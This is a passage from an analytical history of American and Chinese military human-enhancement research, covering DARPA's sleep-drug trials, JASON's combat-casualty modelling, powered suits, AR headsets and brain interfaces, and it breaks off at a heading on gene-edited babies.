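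Halfway through the six years, the most concrete product was a pair of powered legs from the University of California, Berkeley. According to the laboratory's website, they let a person carry about 54 kilograms over any terrain for long periods without undue effort, but this was the builders' own description, not the result of a field trial. DARPA also gave $5.1 million to Trek Aerospace, a small Californian company, to build and test a one-person flying machine, which Trek hoped would cruise at about 97 kilometres an hour. Neither project came close to Gorman's armoured suit, which DARPA and the special forces attempted again from 2013.

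DARPA also funded research on brain implants. With money from a two-year, $19 million programme, Miguel Nicolelis and his team at Duke University put about 100 fine sensors into the brain of an owl monkey and recorded its signals as it moved a joystick. A computer translated the signals into commands that made two robotic arms, one about 950 kilometres away, copy the monkey's arm movements. In a later experiment, a macaque learned to move a cursor without using its arm. The scientists' immediate aim was to help paralysed people, but DARPA hoped that soldiers would one day operate machines by thought.

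The sums were small by Pentagon standards. The published budgets for exoskeletons, brain interfaces and sleep research add up to $79 million over several years, about half of what DARPA planned to spend on biological warfare defence in 2003 alone. The agency also had a budget line for classified programmes, which rose from $118 million in 2002 to $288 million in 2003. There is no public breakdown of that line, so we can't tell whether it included enhancement work. By one estimate, about 85% of DARPA's projects failed.

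### Staying awake for a week

DARPA spent $20 million on its Continuous Assisted Performance programme. The agency's director, Tony Tether, told Congress that the programme aimed to keep soldiers alert and effective for up to seven days in a row, without harming them or using any existing stimulant.

American pilots were still taking amphetamine, usually 5 to 10 milligrams of Dexedrine. In 2002 two F-16 pilots who had taken it bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan by mistake near the end of a ten-hour mission, killing four and wounding eight. The accident showed why the military wanted something better, though it does not prove that the drug was to blame, since the pilots were also tired.

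DARPA's researchers experimented with modafinil, a drug already used to treat narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. Modafinil raises the levels of certain chemical messengers in the brain. But in studies of prolonged wakefulness, 600 milligrams of caffeine, roughly the amount in six cups of coffee, worked about as well as modafinil or amphetamine. Modafinil is still useful to an army, but it does not remove the need for sleep.

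Some other researchers looked to animals such as dolphins and whales, which rest one half of the brain at a time to avoid drowning, and birds that migrate for days without sleeping. A Columbia University group studied why lack of sleep harms some pathways in the human brain less than others, hoping to train soldiers to use the less vulnerable ones. The Salk Institute worked with the confectionery company Mars on an antioxidant found in cocoa.

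### CX717 in monkeys and in people

Ampakines seemed to be the best lead. Nerve cells signal to each other with chemicals such as glutamate, which opens channels called AMPA receptors in the receiving cell. The channels normally close within about two milliseconds. An ampakine holds them open longer, so the same amount of glutamate produces a stronger signal. A strong signal also lets calcium into the cell, which can strengthen the connection for a long time, and most neuroscientists think memory depends on this strengthening. Researchers hoped that a drug that only boosted signals already under way would have fewer side effects than a general stimulant.

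In *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation*, Porrino, Daunais and colleagues (2005) tested an ampakine called CX717 on eleven rhesus monkeys at Wake Forest University, where DARPA was supporting work on these drugs. One of the five authors came from Cortex Pharmaceuticals, which made CX717. In each trial, a monkey saw a picture, waited for up to 30 seconds and then had to find the same picture among two to six. Rested monkeys chose correctly about 75% of the time without the drug and about 90% of the time with it.

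The researchers then kept nine of the monkeys awake for 30 to 36 hours with videos, music, treats and gentle shaking of the cage, and the monkeys' score fell to 63%. An injection of CX717 ten minutes before the test raised it to 84.5%, higher than rested monkeys scored without the drug. Scans showed that activity in most of the affected parts of the brain also returned to its normal pattern.

Cortex soon announced success in people. In May 2005, according to a company statement in DefenceTalk's *DARPA to Sponsor Evaluation of the Ampakine CX717*, a trial at the University of Surrey found that the drug improved wakefulness and performance in men who had gone 27 hours without sleep. The full results of what appears to be the same trial were much weaker. Sixteen men tried a placebo and three doses of the drug, and the researchers' planned analyses showed no consistent benefit from any dose.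 Only an exploratory analysis suggested that the largest dose, 1,000 milligrams, helped with tasks that demand attention.

DARPA paid for the next trial, which was closer to military life. The design that Cortex described matches the trial in *Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007). Forty-eight volunteers worked four nights in a row, with only four hours in bed each day. Twelve took a placebo, and the others took 200, 400 or 1,000 milligrams of CX717 before each shift. Everyone performed worse as the nights went on, and no dose reversed the decline. The drug reduced volunteers' deep sleep during the day.

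Groups of twelve can easily miss a modest benefit, but the benefit in monkeys had been large. The dose does not obviously explain the difference either. The monkeys received 0.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 1,000 milligrams is about 13 per kilogram for a 75-kilogram adult, although an injection in a monkey and a pill in a person are hard to compare. More likely, the two experiments tested different things. The monkeys missed one night of sleep and then did a single memory task, whereas the people lost sleep over several days and worked through the hours when the body clock makes everyone drowsy. Porrino and colleagues had warned that one lost night might affect monkeys more than people. The night-shift trial, in which CX717 showed no benefit, is the better guide to a soldier's week.

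### How JASON measured a soldier's value

None of these experiments could establish what an enhanced soldier would be worth in a war. The Pentagon's research office asked JASON a version of that question: whether an enemy could threaten the United States by enhancing its troops. *Human Performance* (Williams and other JASON members, 2008) included a calculation in its answer, which was unusual in this field.

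They started with a model that Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, published in 1916. Suppose that army A fights army B. The letters A and B also stand for the number of soldiers in each army, and kA and kB for how effective each soldier is, which depends on equipment, training and so on. Lanchester assumed that each army loses soldiers at a rate equal to the number of enemies multiplied by their effectiveness:

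dA/dt = −kB·B

dB/dt = −kA·A

The left-hand side of each equation is the rate at which an army's size changes, and the minus sign means that it shrinks. Multiply the first equation by kA·A and the second by kB·B, and both right-hand sides become −kA·kB·A·B. So kA·A² and kB·B² always fall at the same rate, and the difference between them stays constant throughout the battle:

V = kA·A² − kB·B²

If V is positive, A wins. Suppose that A fights on until B has nobody left. V must be the same at the end as at the start, when the armies had A₀ and B₀ soldiers, and solving for the share of A's soldiers lost gives:

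C = 1 − √(1 − R), where R = (kB·B₀²) / (kA·A₀²)

When R is small, C is roughly half of R. The number of soldiers is squared but their effectiveness is not, so doubling the size of an army helps as much as making every soldier four times as effective.

In JASON's example, two armies of equal size fight, and army A's soldiers are four times as effective as army B's. A wins but loses 13.4% of its force. If A's advantage shrinks by 5%, to 3.8 times, its losses rise to 14.2%. An army of 1,000 would then lose about 142 soldiers instead of 134, and would still win. Making soldiers 16% more effective cuts casualties by about 16%, but a commander could get the same result by bringing 8% more soldiers.

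### Why an Olympic drug is not a battle drug

People expect more from small improvements because they think of sport. An Olympic team comes from the extreme end of a country's range of ability. If performance follows a bell curve and the team takes one young person in 10,000, its members are about 3.5 standard deviations above average by Williams's approximation. If it takes one in 100,000, they are about 4.1 above. The exact values are nearer 3.7 and 4.3, but the gap is about the same. A drug that raised athletes' performance by that gap, about 0.6 standard deviations, would therefore help a team as much as having ten times as many people to choose from. JASON thought this was roughly how East Germany, a small country with a large doping programme, kept up with much bigger ones.

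Bielitzki's joke about an Olympic ban is a poor test of military value, because a drug could be banned from the Olympics and still hardly change a battle. A slight advantage can win an Olympic final because the competitors are all exceptional. Losses in a battle depend on totals across all the soldiers, most of whom are nowhere near that extreme.

Many American special forces soldiers saw themselves as the exception and compared themselves to Olympic athletes. JASON called this a false analogy because special forces seldom compete against an equally elite enemy. A small team usually has to overcome a larger number of ordinary opponents and obstacles, which is closer to Lanchester's battle. The team also already has such a large advantage in skill that a few per cent more adds little.

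JASON's argument depends on one side starting well ahead. If two armies are equal in size and quality, V is zero and in theory they destroy each other. If A's soldiers are instead 5% more effective, the same formula predicts that A wipes out B and keeps about 22% of its force. A small gain can therefore decide a battle between nearly equal armies, as it can in sport. JASON had limited its claim to an army that intends to win with acceptable losses, and real armies usually retreat long before the last soldier falls. But a small gain could still matter in a war between great powers, which might be much more evenly matched than the Americans and the insurgents they were fighting in 2008.

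### What a soldier who slept like a giraffe would be worth

Sleep was different, because the possible gain was large. Williams and the other members changed Lanchester's model in two ways. Let s be the fraction of the day that soldiers spend asleep. They cannot fight during that time, so an army of N soldiers has an effective size of N(1 − s). But soldiers who sleep too little fight badly, so their effectiveness also depends on s. JASON used a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off, the hyperbolic tangent, written tanh(s/s₀). Here s₀ is the soldier's need for sleep, below which performance drops sharply. With everything else held constant, casualties are proportional to:

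g = 1 / [(1 − s)² · tanh(s/s₀)]

More sleep makes the first term in the denominator smaller and the second larger, so there is a best amount somewhere in between. Calculus puts it where s₀·sinh(2s/s₀) = 1 − s, an equation that a computer can solve for any value of s₀. The results for three kinds of soldier are:

| Need for sleep (s₀) | Best amount of sleep | g | Casualties compared with the eight-hour soldier |
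|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6.2 hours | 2.80 | 100% |
| 6 hours | 5.5 hours | 2.32 | 83% |
| 1.9 hours, like a giraffe | 2.9 hours | 1.42 | 51% |

Cutting the need for sleep from eight hours to six therefore reduces casualties by about 17%. The JASON study gives 23%, which does not follow from its equations, but the error does not affect the argument. The study's rougher summary figure, "of order 20 percent", is close enough.

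The giraffe calculation correctly shows that an army whose soldiers needed only 1.9 hours of sleep would suffer about half the casualties. No laboratory was close to achieving this, and even this enhancement would not have made an army unbeatable. An enemy could cancel the advantage with about 40% more troops, because casualties rise with the square of the enemy's numbers and 1.4 squared is about 2. That is a lot of extra soldiers, but a large country could field them.

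The model is rough. JASON chose the tanh curve as a rule of thumb rather than fitting it to measurements. Oddly, a soldier who needs eight hours of sleep and gets all eight is still only 76% as effective as the model's maximum. The model also simplifies battle by leaving out surprise, retreat and loss of morale. Williams expected the United States to spend the following decades fighting enemies who relied on hidden bombs and hit-and-run attacks. The basic equations do not describe that kind of fighting, and Williams pointed to a variant of the model for guerrilla war.

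The model's most serious weakness is that it treats each day separately. It implies that soldiers who need eight hours of sleep can get by on five with only 2% or 3% more casualties, but five hours is not a safe long-term schedule. JASON also cited an experiment in which lapses of attention increased elevenfold among people who spent six hours a night in bed for two weeks, and sixteenfold among those who spent four. Studies in 2021 and 2022 found that an occasional good night repairs only part of the damage and that full recovery takes many nights.

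### Caffeine and the Navy SEALs

JASON also had evidence that a drug can improve soldiers' test scores without improving their shooting. In a trial during the Navy SEALs' "Hell Week", 68 trainees who had barely slept for 72 hours took a placebo or 100, 200 or 300 milligrams of caffeine. The two larger doses clearly improved their vigilance, reaction time and mood, but not their shooting. The effects were strongest an hour after the dose, and some lasted eight hours.

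Rested troops miss about 3% of their targets, but after 72 hours of hard training they missed about 35%. Williams reports that caffeine improved shooting only slightly, while the researchers who ran the trial found no effect. Their companion study, *Caffeine effects on marksmanship during high-stress military training* (2003), was fairly realistic, with 62 trainees dry-firing a disabled rifle in the middle of Hell Week. Caffeine made the exhausted men more alert, but they still could not hold a rifle steady. JASON concluded that nobody should predict performance in a military task from a general test of alertness, which is also a reason to be cautious about the picture-matching results in monkeys.

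### JASON's verdict, and what has changed since

JASON found no serious immediate threat from enhanced enemy soldiers. The group thought an enemy with a real advantage in sleep would be dangerous, but that nobody was likely to gain one soon. It did not expect better training to produce super soldiers. Food supplements had small effects that varied from person to person, and JASON worried more that an enemy could poison them by mixing something like lead salts into products sold in a local market near a base. In a survey covering 2000, 90% of Special Forces soldiers said they took supplements.

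JASON was also unimpressed by brain interfaces. Electrodes on the scalp could send only tens of bits of information a minute, with an average accuracy of 88%, and only if the user kept still. Implants gave clearer signals but had not yet given people better control. Scientists had also sent signals into the brain, steering rats through mazes by stimulating the areas that process whisker sensation and reward. Williams called this "fairly rudimentary".

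Jacobsen's account gives a different impression. Defense One illustrates the warnings defence scientists raised in 2008 with JASON's remark that an enemy might use brain implants for "remote guidance or control of a human being". It leaves out the start of the passage, where JASON wrote that the present technical capabilities "are not impressive". Readers of the shortened quotation could easily mistake a thought experiment for an intelligence warning.

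JASON heard a briefing from Gary Lynch, a leading ampakine researcher, and its study described the monkey results with CX717 at length and urged the Pentagon to watch such drugs closely. The study did not cite the night-shift trial, which had appeared five months earlier and which DARPA had apparently funded. In leaving it out, JASON did not follow its own advice against accepting good news uncritically. The study also called for analysts with better statistical training but misstated what statistical significance means. JASON wrote that a significant result has a 95% chance of being true. Significance means only that a result at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.

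These mistakes made JASON slightly too hopeful about drugs, so correcting them strengthens its main conclusion. CX717, the most promising way to reduce soldiers' need for sleep, failed in people, and newer research on recovery suggests that long-term sleep loss is more harmful than was assumed in the model. DARPA remained interested, and in the same year as the study it listed a "Bio-Revolution" among its nine main areas of research (DARPA, 2008). JASON's judgement of brain interfaces now looks less accurate than its judgement of drugs, because implants have since become much faster and more accurate.

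## 2013 to 2026: American powered suits, headsets and brain interfaces

Between 2013 and 2026, the United States tried to enhance its soldiers with a powered suit of armour, an augmented-reality headset and a non-surgical brain interface. None of the three was in regular use by December 2026. Brain implants for paralysed patients made far more progress, but they require surgery, which healthy soldiers have no good reason to accept.

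### The "Iron Man" suit

At a conference in May 2013, Admiral William McRaven, the head of US Special Operations Command, challenged companies to develop a new combat suit, according to the U.S. Army's *Special Operations Command leads development of 'Iron Man' suit* (2014). The project became the Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit, or TALOS. The command promised a suit by 2018, according to Keller's *SOCOM’s Iron Man suit is officially dead* (2019). *Tactical Assault Light Operator Suit*, a set of briefing slides from the project's task force, JATF-TALOS, describes the plan to combine armour, powered movement, computing, communications, a visual display and weapons in a single system. The slides deal mainly with the risks in the power supply.

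Power was a problem because a battery adds to the weight that the motors have to move. Suppose that everything except the battery, including the wearer, has a mass of m kilograms. The suit uses p watts for each kilogram it moves, the mission lasts T hours, and the battery stores e watt-hours per kilogram. The battery's mass, b, then has to satisfy:

b = pT(m + b) / e

Solving for b gives:

b = m · x / (1 − x), where x = pT / e

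Here x is the battery's share of the total mass. As an illustration, with round numbers that are not from TALOS, suppose the wearer and suit weigh 150 kilograms without the battery, the suit needs 5 watts per kilogram of total mass, and a good lithium battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram. A 12-hour mission then needs 64 kilograms of battery, and a 24-hour mission needs 225. At 40 hours x reaches 1, and no battery is big enough. Heavier armour requires a heavier battery. Fuel stores much more energy per kilogram than a battery, but an engine is hot and noisy, a serious drawback on a night raid.

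Officials lowered expectations before the project ended. "It's not the Iron Man," said James Smith, who ran the command's purchasing, in remarks reproduced in DSIAC's *Sorry, Marvel Fans*. In February 2019 a Navy spokesman told Keller that the prototype was not suitable for operations. The Washington Times (2019) called the powered exoskeleton "a pipe dream" and reported that the project had turned to giving soldiers better data and helping them think. Officials said, as they often do when a programme closes, that the research had produced invaluable technology. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reported that some components might go to other troops.

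### The Army's headset

The Army's own project was the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), based on Microsoft's HoloLens goggles. In November 2018 Microsoft won an agreement worth up to $22 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)*. Each soldier would wear a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a small computer, a radio and three batteries. The display also showed the view from the rifle's sight, so in principle a soldier could aim without raising the rifle to the eye. The Army meant to equip more than 100,000 soldiers.

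The best evidence on how IVAS performed comes from a trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022, which the Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, describes in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its usual equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges by day and night. The company did better on missions with its usual equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and took longer to engage them. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headache, eyestrain or neck strain. They also complained that they could not tell friend from foe.

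Three missions are too few to prove much on their own, but the shooting results and the soldiers' preferences were consistent with them. Of the soldiers who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms in under three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The Army had restricted circulation of the full 79-page report, but a summary reached the press the same month. The findings on hacking and jamming stayed in a classified annex, which is reasonable, since an enemy could use them.

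The Army then ordered two improved versions. In April 2025 it let Microsoft hand the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and cancelled the test of the last version, IVAS 1.2, as DOT&E later reported. In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found that the nearly 10,000 headsets produced "are obsolete and will remain in storage" (quoted in Army Times, 2026). The programme had cost nearly $2 billion. GAO blamed the Army for starting production with little evidence from realistic tests and for not acting on soldiers' feedback. It also found that version 1.2 had not adequately fixed the problems soldiers reported with the earlier versions, including poor performance in low light and the extra weight on their helmets.

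IVAS was not an isolated case. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology.

### The headset's successor

The replacement, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), was still at the prototype stage in late 2026. Anduril, the start-up Rivet and Elbit Systems of America are competing to build it. Anduril won $159 million for its first prototypes and advertised "superhero-like abilities". Anduril's early version consists of display glasses weighing about 110 grams, made with Meta and Oakley, and a bar of night-vision sensors that folds down over them. Soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment tried it in the summer of 2026.

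Quay Barnett, who manages the work at Anduril, then told reporters that the design was not "the right solution for nighttime use", according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). The next version will replace the folding bar with digital night vision, which Barnett said would widen the field of view by about 70%. Anduril is to deliver 170 units of that version, with tests beginning in early 2027. Barnett thought a production contract could come in fiscal year 2028.

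Barnett also said that Anduril had "delivered" the first systems. The company corrected this the same evening, saying that it still owned them and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract. The Rangers' opinions are not public because Anduril was waiting for the Army's permission to quote them. Until the testing office publishes results, claims that SBMC is better than IVAS come from people selling it.

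Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, said the company has delivered 70 prototypes of a simpler pair of smart glasses (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). Marra wants soldiers to give orders to an AI agent, which would then direct the robots and drones. Anduril is also spending its own money on voice control and on advanced AI models that a soldier could wear. Soldiers would then use the headset more to command machines than to see in the dark. If speaking to an AI agent proves fast enough, they would not need a brain interface to command those machines.

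### How a brain interface reads signals

Nerve cells communicate with brief electrical pulses. An electrode inside the brain is close enough to detect pulses from individual cells or small groups. Software then learns which patterns of pulses accompany each intended movement and uses them to control a cursor, a robotic arm or a synthetic voice.

The best implants can now turn attempted speech into words accurately. In July 2023 surgeons at UC Davis Health placed four arrays, with 256 electrodes in all, in the brain of Casey Harrell, who had lost clear speech to the nerve disease ALS. Brown University's *Brain-computer interface allows man with ALS to ‘speak’ again* (2024) describes how the arrays record his attempts to move the muscles used in speech. A computer turns the signals into speech sounds and then words, with up to 97% accuracy. The system decodes commands to the muscles, which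 is far from reading private thoughts.

DARPA has paid for much of the research behind such devices. In one of its programmes, researchers stimulated the memory centres of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in place for treatment. The patients' scores on a picture-memory task rose by 37%, according to *DARPA Neurotechnology* by Codon, a biology newsletter. The electrodes came out after about two weeks. In another project, a paralysed woman with an implant flew a plane in a simulator. But Codon, which compiled a database of DARPA's neurotechnology programmes, estimated that more than a billion dollars in grants had produced almost no technology in wide use among soldiers or veterans.

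Brain implants require surgery, which risks bleeding and infection, and scar tissue can gradually weaken the signal. A patient who cannot speak may gladly accept these drawbacks, but a healthy drone pilot has less reason to, because he or she can use manual controls. DARPA therefore wanted an interface that works from outside the skull.

An electroencephalogram (EEG) already does this with electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes in brain activity within milliseconds but locates them poorly. Each pulse is faint by the time it has crossed the tissue and skull, and the signals spread out and mix because bone conducts electricity badly. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a very large number of cells, much as a microphone outside a stadium picks up the roar of the crowd but not one conversation. A better amplifier makes the mixture louder without separating it.

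Other methods have different weaknesses. *Neurotechnologies for Human Cognitive Augmentation* explains that functional magnetic resonance imaging locates brain activity much more precisely, but it tracks blood flow, which lags that activity by seconds, and it needs a scanner far too big to wear. The brain's magnetic fields pass through bone almost unchanged but are hundreds of millions of times weaker than the Earth's. Light scatters in tissue, and the skull absorbs and distorts ultrasound.

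Volunteers have flown a drone in a laboratory using a scalp cap, Bin He of Carnegie Mellon University says in *Progress in the brain–computer interface* (Li and Zhao, 2019). The task needs only a few slow commands, and a soldier can give better ones with a joystick.

### Targeted Neuroplasticity Training

Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, a DARPA programme announced in 2016, aimed to help people learn skills such as foreign languages or marksmanship about 30% faster by stimulating nerves outside the skull. Most of the work concerned the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem down through the neck. Electrical pulses to this nerve prompt the brain to release chemicals, including noradrenaline and acetylcholine, that help it strengthen recently active connections, so the pulses should come while a person is practising. In people, researchers can deliver them through the skin of the ear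 or neck.

Llanos and colleagues (2020) published one of the clearest results from the programme in *Non-invasive peripheral nerve stimulation selectively enhances speech category learning in adults*. They taught 36 English speakers to recognise the four tones of Mandarin. Some received pulses at the ear, too weak to feel, when they heard the two easier tones. On average, this group classified tones 13% better than people who wore the device without stimulation, and it reached its best level in about half the time. Stimulation during the harder tones did not help. The groups were small, and recognising tones is only a small part of the Mandarin a soldier would need to learn.

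The Air Force has since tested a hand-held stimulator on the neck as an aid to pilot training. Andy McKinley, who ran the tests, said early data showed people retaining about 20% more at first and 35% more after 90 days. These figures are an official claim, given without the underlying data. Even if they are accurate, the method helps people learn faster, which is closer to performance optimisation than to a new ability.

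### N3, the brain interface without surgery

DARPA's most ambitious attempt was Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3. It announced the programme in March 2018 and chose six teams in May 2019. DARPA's *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology* sets the target as a portable device that could read from and write to (that is, stimulate) nerve cells through 16 separate channels within 16 cubic millimetres of brain tissue, in 50 milliseconds. That is the volume of a cube about 2.5 millimetres along each side. Each channel would cover roughly one cubic millimetre, which still contains tens of thousands of nerve cells. This resolution is coarse for an implant but very fine for a device outside the head.

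The teams' methods, as listed in DARPA's *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019), were quite different from each other:

| Team | Reading the brain | Writing to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Battelle | Tiny particles in the brain turn electrical signals into magnetic ones | The same particles work in reverse |
| Carnegie Mellon | Ultrasound guides light into and out of the brain | Overlapping electric fields |
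| Johns Hopkins | Light detects minute changes in active tissue | None |
| PARC | None | Ultrasound and magnetic fields together create small currents |
| Rice | Scattered light | Magnetic fields act on genetically altered nerve cells |
| Teledyne | Sensitive magnetic sensors | Focused ultrasound |

Al Emondi, who managed N3, said that soldiers might one day put on a headset for a mission and set it aside afterwards. Four of the designs fit that description, but Battelle's also needs particles inside the brain, at least temporarily, and Rice's needs a change to the genes of brain cells, which would remain after the soldier removed the headset.

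The published results are advances in physics and biology, but they fall well short of a headset that can steer a drone. Battelle announced that its first phase had shown its particles could convert magnetic energy to electrical energy and back, and could activate nerve cells without contact. In 2022 the Rice team and its partners reported that a magnetic field could make genetically altered fruit flies spread their wings in under a second. The field warmed iron-oxide particles in the flies' brains, and the heat triggered temperature-sensitive channels in chosen cells. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins team described an optical system that detects tissue movements of tens of nanometres during brain activity.

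### Did N3 test its devices on people and then go silent?

Geo News' *Pentagon's 'mind control' program EXPOSED*, a story that spread online, describes N3 as a secret project that reached its final phase and vanished from reports in 2023. It quotes a last update: "Now in Phase 3, the team has initiated testing on human subjects." It adds that nobody knows whether the military has already deployed the device.

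DARPA publicised the programme in a press release that named all six teams and their lead scientists. Carnegie Mellon announced its award of $19.48 million (Durham, 2019, *Team Receives $19 Million from DARPA To Create Noninvasive Brain Interface*), and Codon puts the total budget at $125 million or more. DARPA also said in 2019 that it planned human trials for the last phase of the four-year programme, and that regulators were advising the teams on how to apply for permission.

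The claim that the trials began is weaker. Geo News does not say which team wrote the update or where it appeared, and it cites no paper, trial registration or regulator's approval. A registration would help to confirm the claim, but the lack of one would not refute it, because American law does not require small feasibility studies of devices to be registered. So far the claim is a rumour, but it is plausible because Battelle had said it would prepare for human subjects if it reached the third phase. A first test might also be very modest, such as checking whether a sensor can detect anything through a volunteer's skull.

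The programme's schedule explains the silence. By Geo News' own figures, the three phases lasted 12, 18 and 18 months, so a programme that began in May 2019 would have ended in the spring of 2023, about when it is supposed to have disappeared. DARPA's web page now says "This program is now complete", which does not mean that the programme reached its target. DARPA also told Codon that it is too busy to keep its project pages up to date. The Johns Hopkins results came out after the supposed disappearance.

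Public records cannot rule out a classified successor, but the end of a web page is the only evidence for the suggestion that troops may already be using the device.

### "Cyborg Soldier 2050" as a forecast

*Cyborg Soldier 2050* (Emanuel et al., 2019) lists four enhancements that a study group working for the Department of Defense considered technically feasible by 2050 or earlier: improved eyes, improved hearing, muscle control through a body-wide network of light-emitting sensors, and a two-way link between the brain and machines. The group expected medical demand to drive much of the work and urged the department to settle legal and ethical questions in advance. The report is a forecast by specialists, though popular retellings often confuse it with a description of a programme.

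Most of its predictions are not due for decades, but one can already be checked against events so far. The group anticipated that "specialized operators", including special forces, pilots and drone crews, would use neural implants by 2030. With about three years to go, no American soldier is publicly known to have an implant for enhancement. The medical side of the prediction looks much better, since Harrell's implant does something few people expected so soon. But the group also assumed that a device good enough for patients would be worth an operation for healthy troops.

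*Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* (War on the Rocks, 2026), a survey of fielded Army equipment and DARPA projects, describes the equipment soldiers already have as "relatively modest". It lists night vision, wearable health sensors, and freeze-dried plasma for treating blood loss. The plasma is closely related to the dried platelets that DARPA's researchers were testing in 2002. Its use has spread from special forces to the wider military medical service. DARPA is still funding more ambitious ideas, including brain stimulation to limit the effects of lost sleep and red blood cells that would release helpful compounds under stress.

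## 2014 to 2026: Chinese military brain science and the gene-edited soldier

No public record shows that China has edited the genes of any soldier, although some American officials have warned that it was doing so. The belief that it has comes largely from one sentence that an American intelligence chief published in December 2020 without giving details. Present gene-editing methods are also unlikely to make a healthy adult much stronger or smarter. Chinese officers have, however, written for years about biology as a field of war, and China's military has paid for research on human enhancement since 2016.

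### What Chinese officers have written

Much of what English readers know about these writings comes from Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese defence technology at the Center for a New American Security. Her *Minds at War* (2020) describes a concept she translates as "biological dominance", which Guo Jiwei, a professor at one of the PLA's medical universities, used in the title of a 2010 book. Major General He Fuchu, a more senior advocate of military biotechnology, called it the new "strategic commanding heights" in 2015, when he was president of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS). He later became vice president of the academy that leads all of the PLA's scientific research.

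The PLA is interested in enhancement largely because its writers expect AI to make battles faster and more complicated, and they worry that commanders will not keep up. They have considered ways to improve human thinking, including the drug modafinil, magnetic stimulation of the brain and direct links between brains and machines. DARPA made a similar argument in 2002, when it called the human the weakest link.

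Kania lists four aims that PLA writers give for brain research: imitating the brain in computers, controlling machines with the brain, enhancing the brain, and controlling an enemy's brain. The Chinese terms for the second and fourth are easy to confuse, and both can be translated as "brain control". *Naokong* usually refers to a brain-computer interface, with which a person steers a machine. *Kongnao*, the same two characters in reverse order, refers to interfering with someone else's mind.

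The 2017 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, mentions "specific ethnic genetic attacks", meaning weapons that would harm people of a particular ancestry. The 2020 edition also treats biotechnology as new territory for the military, according to Biberman (2024). American accounts often discuss genetic weapons together with soldier enhancement, although such weapons would not enhance anyone.

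These books and articles are good evidence only of interest. Kania writes that it "remains to be seen" whether some of the ideas are feasible. *Chinese Expectations for Biotechnology and Cognitive Enhancement* (Wortzel, 2022) also studied PLA writings on the subject, but it drew on some of the same books, so the two studies are not independent.

PLA writers also worry about foreign programmes, sometimes without good reason. In *China’s Military Biotech Frontier*, Kania and VornDick (2019) found them discussing a Russian "zombie gun" and supposed Israeli plans for genetic weapons against Arabs. PLA writers also noticed when DARPA opened its Biological Technologies Office in 2014. American research therefore encouraged some of the Chinese interest that American officials now cite as a threat.

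### What the military has paid for

The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's armed forces. Since 2016 its science and technology arm has funded projects on military brain science, human performance enhancement, materials and machines that imitate living things, and what it calls "new concept" biotechnology. Kania documents this funding from Chinese publications but gives no budgets or results for the enhancement projects. She infers that the brain research runs alongside the China Brain Project, a civilian programme planned for 2016 to 2030, partly because a professor at a military medical university works on both.

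The most specific document is a 2016 doctoral dissertation by an AMMS student on how to evaluate human enhancement. According to Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019), also by Kania and VornDick, the student named CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point to disable or change a gene, as one of three main technologies that might make troops more effective, and argued that China should "grasp the initiative" in developing it. But the supporting research was about modafinil and magnetic stimulation. The dissertation shows that someone at the PLA's main medical research academy took the idea seriously, but it does not show that the military had a programme to pursue it.

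### Brain interfaces at military institutes

Chinese military work on brain-computer interfaces is much better documented than any work on enhancing soldiers' genes. A team under Hu Dewen at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology has studied these interfaces for more than 20 years. Its members have used electrical signals from the scalp to operate a robot, drive a vehicle and control a computer. At the PLA's Information Engineering University, Tong Li has reportedly used similar signals to control a drone. Wang Changyong of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences has worked with scalp signals and with implants in macaques.

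The scalp experiments resemble American ones, and both are limited because the skull blurs the signals. None of Kania's examples is a trial in which an interface helped a soldier fight better.

The plans are more ambitious than the results. Officials in Tianjin called for research on brain-controlled unmanned systems and automatic sniper rifles. Wu Haitao, an AMMS researcher, has proposed connecting soldiers' brains in a network so that a commander and a unit could share information instantly, but admits that the technology is "far from mature". In an experiment at Zhejiang University, a person wearing a brain interface guided a live rat through a maze using electrodes in the rat's brain. American scientists had already steered rats with electrodes by 2008. The Zhejiang experiment was new because the commands came from a human brain, though they were still only simple directions.

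Chinese civilian researchers have since moved on to implants in people. In June 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced that a man who had lost all four limbs was playing chess and racing games through a brain implant. The following month, China's industry ministry and six other government bodies issued a plan for the brain-interface industry. It called for breakthroughs in the main technologies by 2027 and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. Military-civil fusion gives the PLA a way to use such work, but without a contract or a joint paper, the PLA's interest in a particular civilian device is an inference. Chinese soldiers would also need the same surgery as American soldiers to receive an implant.

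### The gene-edited babies

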